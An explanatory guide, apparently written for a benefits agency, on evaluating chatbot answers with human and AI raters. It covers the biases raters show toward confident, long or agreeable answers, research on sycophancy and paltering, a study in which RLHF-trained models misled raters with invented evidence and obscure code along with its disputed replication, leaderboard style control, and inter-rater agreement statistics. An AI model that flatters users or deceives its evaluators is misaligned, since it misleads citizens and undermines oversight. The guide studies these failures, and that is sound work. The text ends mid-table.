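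They recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, since an AI that answers at random can pass when people barely agree. An AI can also pass by following the majority of raters while ignoring a smaller group with different views. The agency should therefore test caseworkers and citizens separately if the two groups judge answers differently.

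## How answers mislead the people who rate them

Suppose a citizen asks the benefits chatbot when applications close, and a rater compares two answers. One is a single line: "I think it's 31 March, but please check." The other has a heading and four bullet points, and confidently gives the deadline as 31 May. The longer answer is wrong. The rater can see its length, layout and confidence immediately, but has to look up the agency's rules to discover the error.

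A conscientious rater who is short of time may well choose the wrong answer. An AI judge whose ratings closely match people's will repeat the mistake, and a model trained on such choices will learn to write more answers like the one chosen.

### Confident answers seem more accurate

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured the effect of confidence by changing the tone of AI answers. The researchers gave five language models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive, and also generated answers with no such instruction. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

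| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, so their percentages are rough. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for errors. But neither the small sample nor the difference in length explains why crowdworkers noticed so few of the errors in the assertive answers.

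The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, which implies they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they also had to look for six other kinds of error.

When a separate group gave answers an overall score from 1 to 5, factual errors lowered the score much less than refusing a reasonable request did. Longer answers scored higher until they became repetitive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers were equally good. They called this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in other ways too.

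Those models are long out of date, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar side effect. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but on one of the study's tests it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A benefits chatbot would be paltering if it told a citizen "many people in your situation qualify" with no information about whether that person did.

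### Agreeing with the user

Raters can also see at once whether an answer agrees with the user. If a citizen writes, "I have until 31 May, right?", the reply "Yes, exactly" is pleasant to read. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

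To find out whether human ratings encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted this model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

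Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if there is no difference. Each α is that feature's weight in people's choices. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it was not trained on, about as many as a much larger preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people chose. Truthful answers also did better, so the ratings did not reward falsehood in general. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The preferences for agreement and truth conflict when the user is mistaken, because an answer then can't both agree with the user and be true.

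Sharma and colleagues tested that situation with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They could not look anything up, which made the task harder. But they did not necessarily share the misconception, and someone who rates a reply to their own question may be easier to persuade.

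The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had similar weaknesses. It scored the answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the answer that agreed, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. The benefits chatbot should therefore explain its corrections, for instance by quoting the rule that sets the deadline.

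Even an occasional preference for agreement can have a large effect in training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mathematically, using a method in which the chatbot drafts several answers and a reward model selects the one it scores highest. Suppose the chatbot agrees with the mistaken deadline in 20% of its drafts. If the reward model scores agreement above correction on this question, selecting from eight drafts raises the chance of an agreeing answer to 83% (1 − 0.8⁸), because one agreeing draft is enough. If the reward model favours correction, selection almost eliminates the error. A reward model that is right on most questions can therefore make the chatbot worse on the rest.

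Sharma and colleagues found that picking the best of several drafts with the Claude 2 preference model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased others. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so this stage can't be the only cause.

Recent models still have the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every model with further training did drop answers for this reason. When the objection named another answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training included example answers as well as preferences, so this doesn't prove that ratings were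 responsible.

Further training can also reduce sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared two of Meta's Llama models built on the same base, and found that the newer one agreed with false statements about a tenth as often. But preference training made a smaller Mistral model 3.6 times as sycophantic. Those preferences came from an AI judge, so AI raters can reward agreement too.

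Recent research offers less evidence about the raters themselves. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and pointed out that it does not measure how people perceive the answers. User feedback can contribute to sycophancy, as OpenAI concluded after it began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Can training teach a model to fool its raters?

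*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. People judged answers that a model wrote before and after RLHF, without being told which version had written each one.

In the question-answering task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program in Python. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run their own tests.

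The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare AI models. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because this imitated how people had checked programs in a trial.

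| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

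Raters approved more answers after training, but true accuracy barely changed. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy fell from about 52% to 50%, roughly the level of guessing. A developer who looked only at the approval figures would have thought all three models had improved.

The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. In one case, a program passed all the raters' tests but failed 73% of the full test set.

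Short checking times probably explain part of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take about 15 minutes to read. Raters used the full three minutes they had and could only search for relevant parts. The questions were answerable, since the dataset's correct answers came from people with no time limit. But the limits were the same before and after training, so they can't by themselves explain why raters got worse. Wen and colleagues did not repeat the study with longer limits, so it is unknown how much of the effect would remain.

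Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages at all, so they could not check whether an answer was correct. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and making its arguments sound better was one of the few ways left to earn a higher reward.

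Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning step must account for some of the difference from the original result.

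They did not repeat the human study, the other question-answering experiment or the programming training. But they found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

The failed replication doesn't change the finding that Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers, but it gives good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF would produce a model that misleads people this often. Wen and colleagues' own results also support this doubt. When they rewarded the model only for correct answers, accuracy rose and approval of wrong answers increased much less. Before the benefits agency trains its chatbot, it should make sure that both the chatbot and the reward model receive all the rules that apply to each question.

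### Correcting leaderboards for style

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, ranks models by its users' votes. Each user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, explained in *Does style matter?* (2024) how it corrects the ranking for the length and layout of answers, a method it calls style control.

The correction adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

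P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + γz)))

Here sA and sB are the scores of the two AI models, z measures how much longer A's answer is, and γ is the effect of length on votes. The value of z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, put on a standard scale. An extra 20 tokens therefore matter much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. The full version has similar terms for headings, lists and bold text. Fitting it to all the votes at once gives the effect of each style feature and a score for each AI model with those effects removed.

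Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are otherwise equal, an advantage of one unit in length gives the longer answer 56% of the votes. Some models' positions in the ranking changed a lot. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The benefits agency could use the same method. Suppose its new chatbot beats the old one in 60% of comparisons, a score difference of 0.405, and its answers are one unit longer. If length has the same effect as on the leaderboard, it accounts for 0.249 of the difference. With the remaining 0.156, the new chatbot would win only 54% of comparisons between answers of equal length. To estimate the effect of length from its own data, the agency needs comparisons in which the difference in length varies. If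 the new answers were always longer by the same proportion, it could not separate the effect of length from the chatbot's quality.

Style control can also discount real quality. An answer that includes the deadline and the office's address is longer than one that omits them, and it deserves to win partly because of that extra information. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better. It proposed randomised trials to measure the effect of style properly.

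The correction also covers only the features that someone has chosen to measure. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and how positive the answer sounds, but LMArena noted that positive answers might also be better ones. Adjusting for style also doesn't show whether a fact, such as a date, is right. If two answers have the same length, layout and tone, and voters don't check the facts, the wrong one can still win half the time.

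The effects of style also depend on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of search tools in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it found that voters favoured the answer on the left in comparisons inserted into ongoing chats, and it added a term for that too. Scale AI, which supplies training data, also uses style control on its leaderboard, according to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

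Developers can also adapt a model to the voters' preferences. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta had not made it clear enough that the version of Llama 4 it entered was "customized" for human preference. LMArena promised to add the publicly available version and change its rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

### Which remedies work?

Asking about accuracy and style separately does not reliably stop style from affecting accuracy ratings. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers a separate question about factual errors, and an assertive tone still misled them. The researchers also included answers to different prompts. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. A bad overall impression had apparently affected their judgement of the facts.

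Separate questions did have the benefit that people who checked for specific errors first gave those errors more weight in their overall score. The agency should therefore ask its specific factual questions before asking for an overall score.

Giving raters a source or a way to run tests isn't enough either, if they have to find the relevant part or write the tests themselves. Wen and colleagues' raters had the whole passage or could run the program, and the trained models' answers still misled them. In the trial for the programming task, people wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, while the full set contained about 34. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study described earlier, short quotations from search results did help raters, at least until they gained practice. If the agency shows raters the relevant rule, someone other than the chatbot should select it, since a chatbot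 can quote a passage that seems to support its mistake.

Raters need more time when they can't read the source within the limit, but none of these studies tested extra time on its own. Wen and colleagues' programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and still made more mistakes. In the CriticGPT study, OpenAI's contractors spent about 50 minutes on each answer and also missed many planted bugs. Extra time is most likely to help when raters have a specific check to do, such as comparing each date with the rules.

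The case for expert raters is stronger, although the evidence doesn't separate the effects of expertise and effort. Hosking and colleagues found far more errors than their crowdworkers did, but they were also running the study and checked with unusual care. General programming experience was not enough for the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study. The agency needs people who already know the benefit rules, because a caseworker who knows them can recognise a wrong deadline without first suspecting it.

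Hiding a model's name prevents raters from favouring a company they like, but it doesn't stop length, confidence or flattery from influencing them. Wen and colleagues' raters did not know which model they were judging, and neither do voters on Arena. Users can sometimes get a model to reveal its identity, so Arena discards votes from conversations in which they try. These were just under 4% of the total in July 2025. In 2026 Arena found that when a comparison began partway through a chat, voters favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, perhaps because the new answer continued in a familiar style. The agency can reduce this risk by starting each comparison in a new conversation, or by having a third model write the earlier replies.

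## Measuring agreement between raters

Even caseworkers who know the benefit rules well will sometimes reach different verdicts on the same answer. To find out how often, the agency can have two or more of them judge the same answers without seeing each other's verdicts. Several statistics measure agreement, and the same set of verdicts can score poorly on one and excellently on another.

### The main statistics

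Percent agreement is the simplest:

percent agreement = answers on which both raters gave the same verdict ÷ answers that both judged

With three or more raters, researchers usually average agreement over all pairs of raters. If three raters split two to one on an answer, only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that answer is 33%.

Some of this agreement is luck. Two raters who toss a coin for every pass or fail will agree half the time. Several statistics therefore subtract an estimate of chance agreement:

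(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative score means less than chance. Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1 all have this form but estimate chance differently. For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave out their usual mix of verdicts at random:

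kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = (A's share of "safe" × B's share of "safe") + (A's share of "unsafe" × B's share of "unsafe")

AC1 replaces pₑ with a different estimate. If π is the share of all verdicts that are "safe", then

AC1 = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on testing AI models, recommends it for messy data because it still works when some raters skipped some items.

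The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement between raters who give numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters.

| Statistic | Raters | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Any verdicts, but it includes luck |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Categories such as safe and unsafe |
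| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered scores, with partial credit for near misses |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any number, with equally many verdicts on each item | Categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Categories, ordered scores or numbers, even with gaps |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Categories, especially when one is rare (AC2 is the version for ordered scores) |
| ICC | Two or more | Numerical scores |

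An ICC can describe one rater's scores or an average of several raters' scores, so readers need to know which is reported. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), the ICC for a single person's ratings was 0.49 to 0.55, depending on which quality they rated. By the standard formula for averages, the mean of three such ratings would have an ICC of about 0.74 to 0.78. Some versions of the ICC also ignore constant differences in strictness, so two raters can agree perfectly even if one always scores a point lower than the other.

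### A worked example

Suppose two raters mark 100 of the chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe:

| | B says safe | B says unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says safe | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A says unsafe | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 90 + 2 answers, so percent agreement is 92%.

For kappa, each rater says "safe" 94% of the time. If they did so at random, they would both say "safe" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of answers and both say "unsafe" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%. Chance agreement is therefore 88.72%:

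kappa = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.0328 / 0.1128 = 0.29

For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 11.28%:

AC1 = (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.8072 / 0.8872 = 0.91

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also come to 0.29 here, because they estimate chance in nearly the same way as Cohen's kappa.

### Why rare verdicts cause trouble

The gap between 0.29 and 0.91 exists because unsafe answers are rare. Two people who each labelled answers "safe" at random 94% of the time would agree on 89% of them. The raters could therefore exceed chance agreement by at most 11 percentage points, and they exceeded it by about 3.

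AC1 assumes that raters usually know what they think and only occasionally guess. When nearly all the verdicts are the same, it assumes that few answers were hard enough to need a guess, so it attributes little of the agreement to chance. Neither account of chance agreement is obviously right, because nobody observes how often raters guess.

Numerical scores can show a similar gap when most of them are close together. For *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators scored the evidence and justifications that AI models produced for fact-checked claims in German. AC2 was 0.76 overall and consistently higher than Krippendorff's alpha. The researchers think the low alpha reflects the narrow range of the scores more than serious disagreement, since 73% of score pairs differed by no more than one point.

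What the agency most needs to know is whether its raters agree about the unsafe answers. In the worked example, at least one rater flagged ten answers, but both flagged only two of them. Agreement on a single verdict is

2 × (both gave the verdict) / (A's total for it + B's total for it)

This is 4 / 12, or 33%, for "unsafe" and 180 / 188, or 96%, for "safe". When one rater flags an answer, the other flags it only a third of the time. If the agency had one person check each answer, whether an answer got flagged would depend heavily on who read it. The macro-F1 score that Zheng and colleagues used for their physicians is the average of these two figures, here 0.65.

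Two changes to the example show how each statistic can mislead:

| Situation | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both say safe on 46 and unsafe on 46, and they split 4 and 4 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 92% |
| A flags six answers, but B calls everything safe | 94% | 0 | 0.94 | 0% |

In the second row, the raters disagree exactly as often as before, but kappa almost triples because unsafe answers are now common. A low kappa can therefore reflect the mix of answers as well as the quality of the raters. In the last row, B might not be reading the answers at all, but only kappa and the agreement on "unsafe" indicate a problem, while percent agreement and AC1 both go up.

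Kappa is also imprecise when few answers fall into the rare category. In the original example, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.65. The agency should therefore publish the table of counts, from which readers can calculate any of these statistics, along with the agreement on each verdict and a margin of error. It should also add more answers to the sample that are likely to be unsafe, and report those separately.

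An overall agreement figure can also hide items on which raters barely agree. When Zheng and colleagues compared the verdicts of their two groups of physicians case by case, macro-F1 fell below 0.6 in only 5–7% of cases for the three AI models with the highest agreement, but in more than 28% of cases for the two with the lowest.

### Agreement with oneself

A rater who judges the same answer again a week or two later may reach a different verdict. Researchers call the consistency of one person's judgements intra-rater reliability, and they can measure it with the same statistics by treating the two occasions as two raters.

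Raters who contradict themselves can't agree reliably with anyone else. Suppose that two raters agree on 75% of pass-or-fail verdicts, and each repeats their own verdict only 82% of the time. Raters would be this consistent if they had settled opinions but recorded the wrong verdict in 10% of cases. Two such raters would agree only 82% of the time even if their opinions were identical, so 75% agreement implies that they hold the same opinion on about 89% of answers. If each repeats their own verdict 98% of the time, the same 75% implies a shared opinion on only about 76%. The agency would have to find out why the more consistent raters differ, whereas the less consistent pair may mainly need more time or clearer questions.

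Researchers need enough repeated questions to measure self-agreement. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports self-agreement alongside agreement between people, which is good practice, but its raters saw only five questions twice. A rater who repeats only 55% of their verdicts would still have a 5% chance of matching all five. Raters may also remember their earlier verdicts, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

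Inconsistent raters can also change the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that rater inconsistency did not average out in two datasets of human feedback. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

A whole team's standards can drift too. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. A change in how often raters preferred one kind would have suggested that their standards were changing, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

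### Agreement in well-known datasets

Published agreement figures often differ in whose judgements they compare. In the summarisation project, raters chose the better of two summaries, and OpenAI's researchers judged some of the same pairs. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement among the contractors who produced the training data and, separately, among a group who produced none of it. Anthropic compared its researchers' choices with those of crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The figures in *Llama 2* (2023) come from tests of Meta's finished models, in which three people judged each item.

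| Project | Who judged the same items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, 2020 | Raters and other raters | 72% |
| Summarisation, 2020 | Raters and researchers | 77% |
| Summarisation, 2020 | Researchers and other researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Contractors who produced training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Contractors who produced none | 77.3% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers and crowdworkers | About 63% |
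| Llama 2, 2023, helpfulness | Three raters | AC2 of 0.37–0.55 |
| Llama 2, 2023, safety | Three raters | AC2 of 0.70–0.95 |

If raters pick each of two options about half the time, kappa is roughly 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of cases in which they agree. Agreement of 72% corresponds to a kappa of 0.44, and agreement of 63% to only 0.26.

Anthropic's low figure has several possible explanations. The company let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and it chose them for the quality of their conversations, not for how often they agreed with others. The researchers also suspected that the roughly 320 comparisons they checked were unusually difficult. The preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices. A model trained on many people's choices can average out some of their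 individual mistakes.

In OpenAI's results, researchers agreed with one another no more often than they agreed with the raters, so researchers' judgements are not necessarily a reliable standard. The second group of InstructGPT contractors took no screening test, but they agreed with one another more often than the screened group did.

Llama 2's agreement figures are much higher for safety than for helpfulness. But AC2 was highest for models that rarely broke the safety rules, and when violations are rare, AC1 and AC2 can stay high even if raters disagree about them. Meta chose these statistics because it found them the most stable, but without the counts, readers can't tell how well its raters agreed on violations.

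More recent projects cover a wider range of tasks. *TaP* (2025) describes a method for generating preference data and checks how well people agree. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had pairs of people decide whether an AI model's response broke a particular rule, and *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) had people score conversations from 1 to 5.

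| Project | Who judged the same items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *TaP*, 2025 | People choosing between answers | Nearly 80% |
| Research reports, 2026 | Three experts for each pair of reports | 71.4% (Fleiss' kappa 0.43) |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, 2026 | Two people for each response | 88.9% (kappa 0.76) |
| *Clarify User Expertise*, 2026 | People scoring the same conversation | AC2 of 0.52–0.87 |

The experts on research reports agreed about as often in 2026 as the raters of summaries did in 2020. Long research reports are much harder to judge than short summaries, so the similar rates don't show that raters have failed to improve. Agreement varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. All three experts chose the same report in 57.8% of comparisons. This is lower than the 71.4% agreement between two experts because two of the three still agree when the vote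 is split.

The researchers treated 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model that learns to predict these choices. Whether agreement between people limits a model in this way depends on why they disagree. It does if the experts all agree on some pairs and the rest are toss-ups. But if every pair has one better report, and each expert independently picks it 83% of the time, two experts would still agree in about 71% of cases, while a model that always picked the better report would match the majority of three experts 92% of the time.

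### What "substantial" agreement means

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. On this scale, agreement is "almost perfect" if kappa is above 0.80, "substantial" if it is above 0.60, "moderate" above 0.40, "fair" above 0.20, and "slight" from there down to 0. A negative kappa counts as "poor".

Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary, and the worked example shows that the labels can mislead. The two raters' kappa of 0.29 counts as "fair" agreement, but the same number of disagreements would count as "almost perfect" if unsafe answers were as common as safe ones. The confidence interval for the original kappa runs from "poor" to "substantial". The scale was meant for kappa, but if it were applied to AC1, the original verdicts would count as "almost perfect" agreement.

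The labels also don't account for the consequences of a disagreement. The kappa of 0.76 in *EUDAIMONIA* counts as "substantial", but the two people still disagreed about one response in nine. That may be good enough for comparing the tone of two chatbots, but it would worry an agency that had to decide whether an answer revealed someone's personal details.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports agreement more carefully, with a separate kappa for each criterion. It compares the original labels for 50 chatbot conversations with a second set and finds a kappa of 0.87 for naturalness, 0.78 for helpfulness and 0.62 for factual accuracy. The researchers decline to attach a verbal label to the average, because it mixes different kinds of kappa. The separate figures are also more useful, because an agency couldn't tell from an average that accuracy was the problem. Disagreements about accuracy typically arose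 when an omission counted as a factual gap in one set of labels but not in the other. This is the same problem as the missing deadline, and an agency could fix it in its guideline.

### How to raise agreement without better judgement

Developers can raise agreement by asking a narrower question. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful answers, researchers and crowdworkers at first disagreed about whether a harmless answer also had to be correct, and about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers concluded that their criteria were too simple and changed them, which raised agreement by about 15%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

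Some of this was a real improvement, because the workers now knew what the researchers wanted. But the researchers accepted a batch of work only if they agreed with at least 90% of the verdicts they inspected, so the workers also had good reason to learn the researchers' opinions. Narrow questions can also leave out what matters. The agency's raters would agree almost perfectly on "Does the answer contain a date?", even if the date was wrong. Narrow criteria also help explain why experts agreed much more often in *MKA* than in *GDPval*.

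Leaving out hard items has a similar effect. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries, where both came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the easiest, where one was written by a person. A sample with equal numbers of both would give about 72%. Dropping the hard pairs would raise this to about 80% without anyone judging better. Many projects do this to some extent. OpenAI ignored comparisons in which either rater was indifferent, and Anthropic kept only those in which the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest preference.

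Letting raters confer raises agreement further. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with one another. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, advise caution about this figure because psychological research shows that people in groups tend to conform and don't necessarily reach better judgements. The agency should therefore calculate agreement from the verdicts raters gave before any discussion. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) does this, reporting only the raters' independent scores.

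Pooling scores for different qualities can also raise measured agreement. Suppose two raters give every answer a 4 or 5 for grammar and a 1 or 2 for relevance, choosing between the two numbers at random. Their agreement on each quality is no better than chance. But if researchers put all the scores into one calculation, weighted kappa is about 0.90, because both raters score grammar higher than relevance. According to the study of AI in drug discovery, pooling raised the overall figures there in the same way.

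Partial credit for near misses can also have a large effect. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored AI summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5. On one quality, they gave the same score only 64% of the time, but AC2 was 0.93 because most scores were high and the two annotators were nearly always within a point of each other. That high AC2 is reassuring if a one-point difference doesn't matter, but it would be misleading if the agency rejected every answer that scored below 5.

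Higher agreement between raters does not necessarily produce better training data. When OpenAI left out judgements of summaries by the raters who agreed least with others, its reward model did not improve. Removing judgements in which raters had little confidence made the model worse, so even these judgements contained some useful information.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose both of the agency's raters are using last year's leaflet, which gives an old deadline. Of 100 answers, 15 are faulty. Ten of these repeat the old deadline, so both raters pass them. Both correctly fail the other five and pass the 85 answers without faults. Percent agreement is 100%, and kappa, AC1 and alpha are all 1, but the raters have missed two-thirds of the faulty answers. Asking each of them to judge the answers again would produce the same perfect score.

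Anthropic's crowdworkers often mistakenly preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Clicking a link would have exposed the problem, but the company had not expected them to do much fact-checking. If two crowdworkers both chose such an answer, their shared mistake would raise the measured agreement between them.

AI judges can be more consistent than people without being more accurate. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. Models that learned from similar data may share the same tendencies.

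*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023) reports 91–97% agreement between two runs of ChatGPT, 79% between trained annotators and 56% between crowdworkers. The ChatGPT figure is not directly comparable to the human ones because it measures the model's agreement with itself. Across the study, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was only 0.36.

A change to the test can expose some shared mistakes. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of AI judges that favour whichever answer comes first. These judges may agree perfectly as long as they all see the answers in the same order, but each will pick the other answer if the developer swaps the order and asks again. Swapping the answers would not reveal the old deadline, so someone has to compare a sample of the verdicts with the current rules.

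## Telling rater error from real difference of opinion

When raters disagree, the agency has to find out why before it decides what to do with their verdicts. Suppose a citizen who can't afford food this week asks the benefits chatbot how to claim. The chatbot explains the application correctly and suggests asking relatives for help until the first payment arrives. Six of ten raters pass this answer and four fail it. If the four misread it, someone should correct their verdicts. If they believe a public service shouldn't tell people to depend on their families, they haven't made a mistake, and the agency has to decide whether its chatbot should suggest asking relatives for help.

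### Five causes and their tests

| Cause | How it could arise here | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater overlooks the explanation of how to apply | Show the same answer again, at least 20 items later | The verdict changes, and the rater can say which one was the mistake |
| Unclear instructions | The guideline doesn't cover help from outside the agency | Give half the raters a clearer guideline | Those raters agree more often than the rest |
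| Different readings of a word | "Helpful" means solving tonight's problem to one rater and explaining the benefit to another | Ask raters what they took the word to mean | Each rater is consistent, but their definitions differ |
| Opinion made up on the spot | A rater has never considered the question and reacts to whichever sentence stands out | Reword the answer without changing its meaning, or shuffle the order of the items | The verdict changes with the wording or the order |
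| Difference in values | A rater thinks the state shouldn't send people to their relatives | Use all of these tests, and add other answers that raise the same issue | The verdict stays the same throughout |

A rater who changes their verdict on a repeated answer may have slipped or may never have had an opinion, so the agency should ask them about it. Repeating answers also can't reveal that raters interpret a word differently, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will give the same verdict every time. To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reach their judgements. They also suggest testing for differential item functioning, where groups that otherwise rate alike answer a particular question differently.

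Repeating items is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues advise repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. On a project with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Rewording items takes more care, because a small addition can change the question. For example, adding "and complete" to "Is this response accurate?" means raters must also judge completeness.

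### Four types of response

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that ratings of AI answers have the same problem, and they sort ratings into four types:

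| Type | What it means | Example of one person's scores (out of 100) | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
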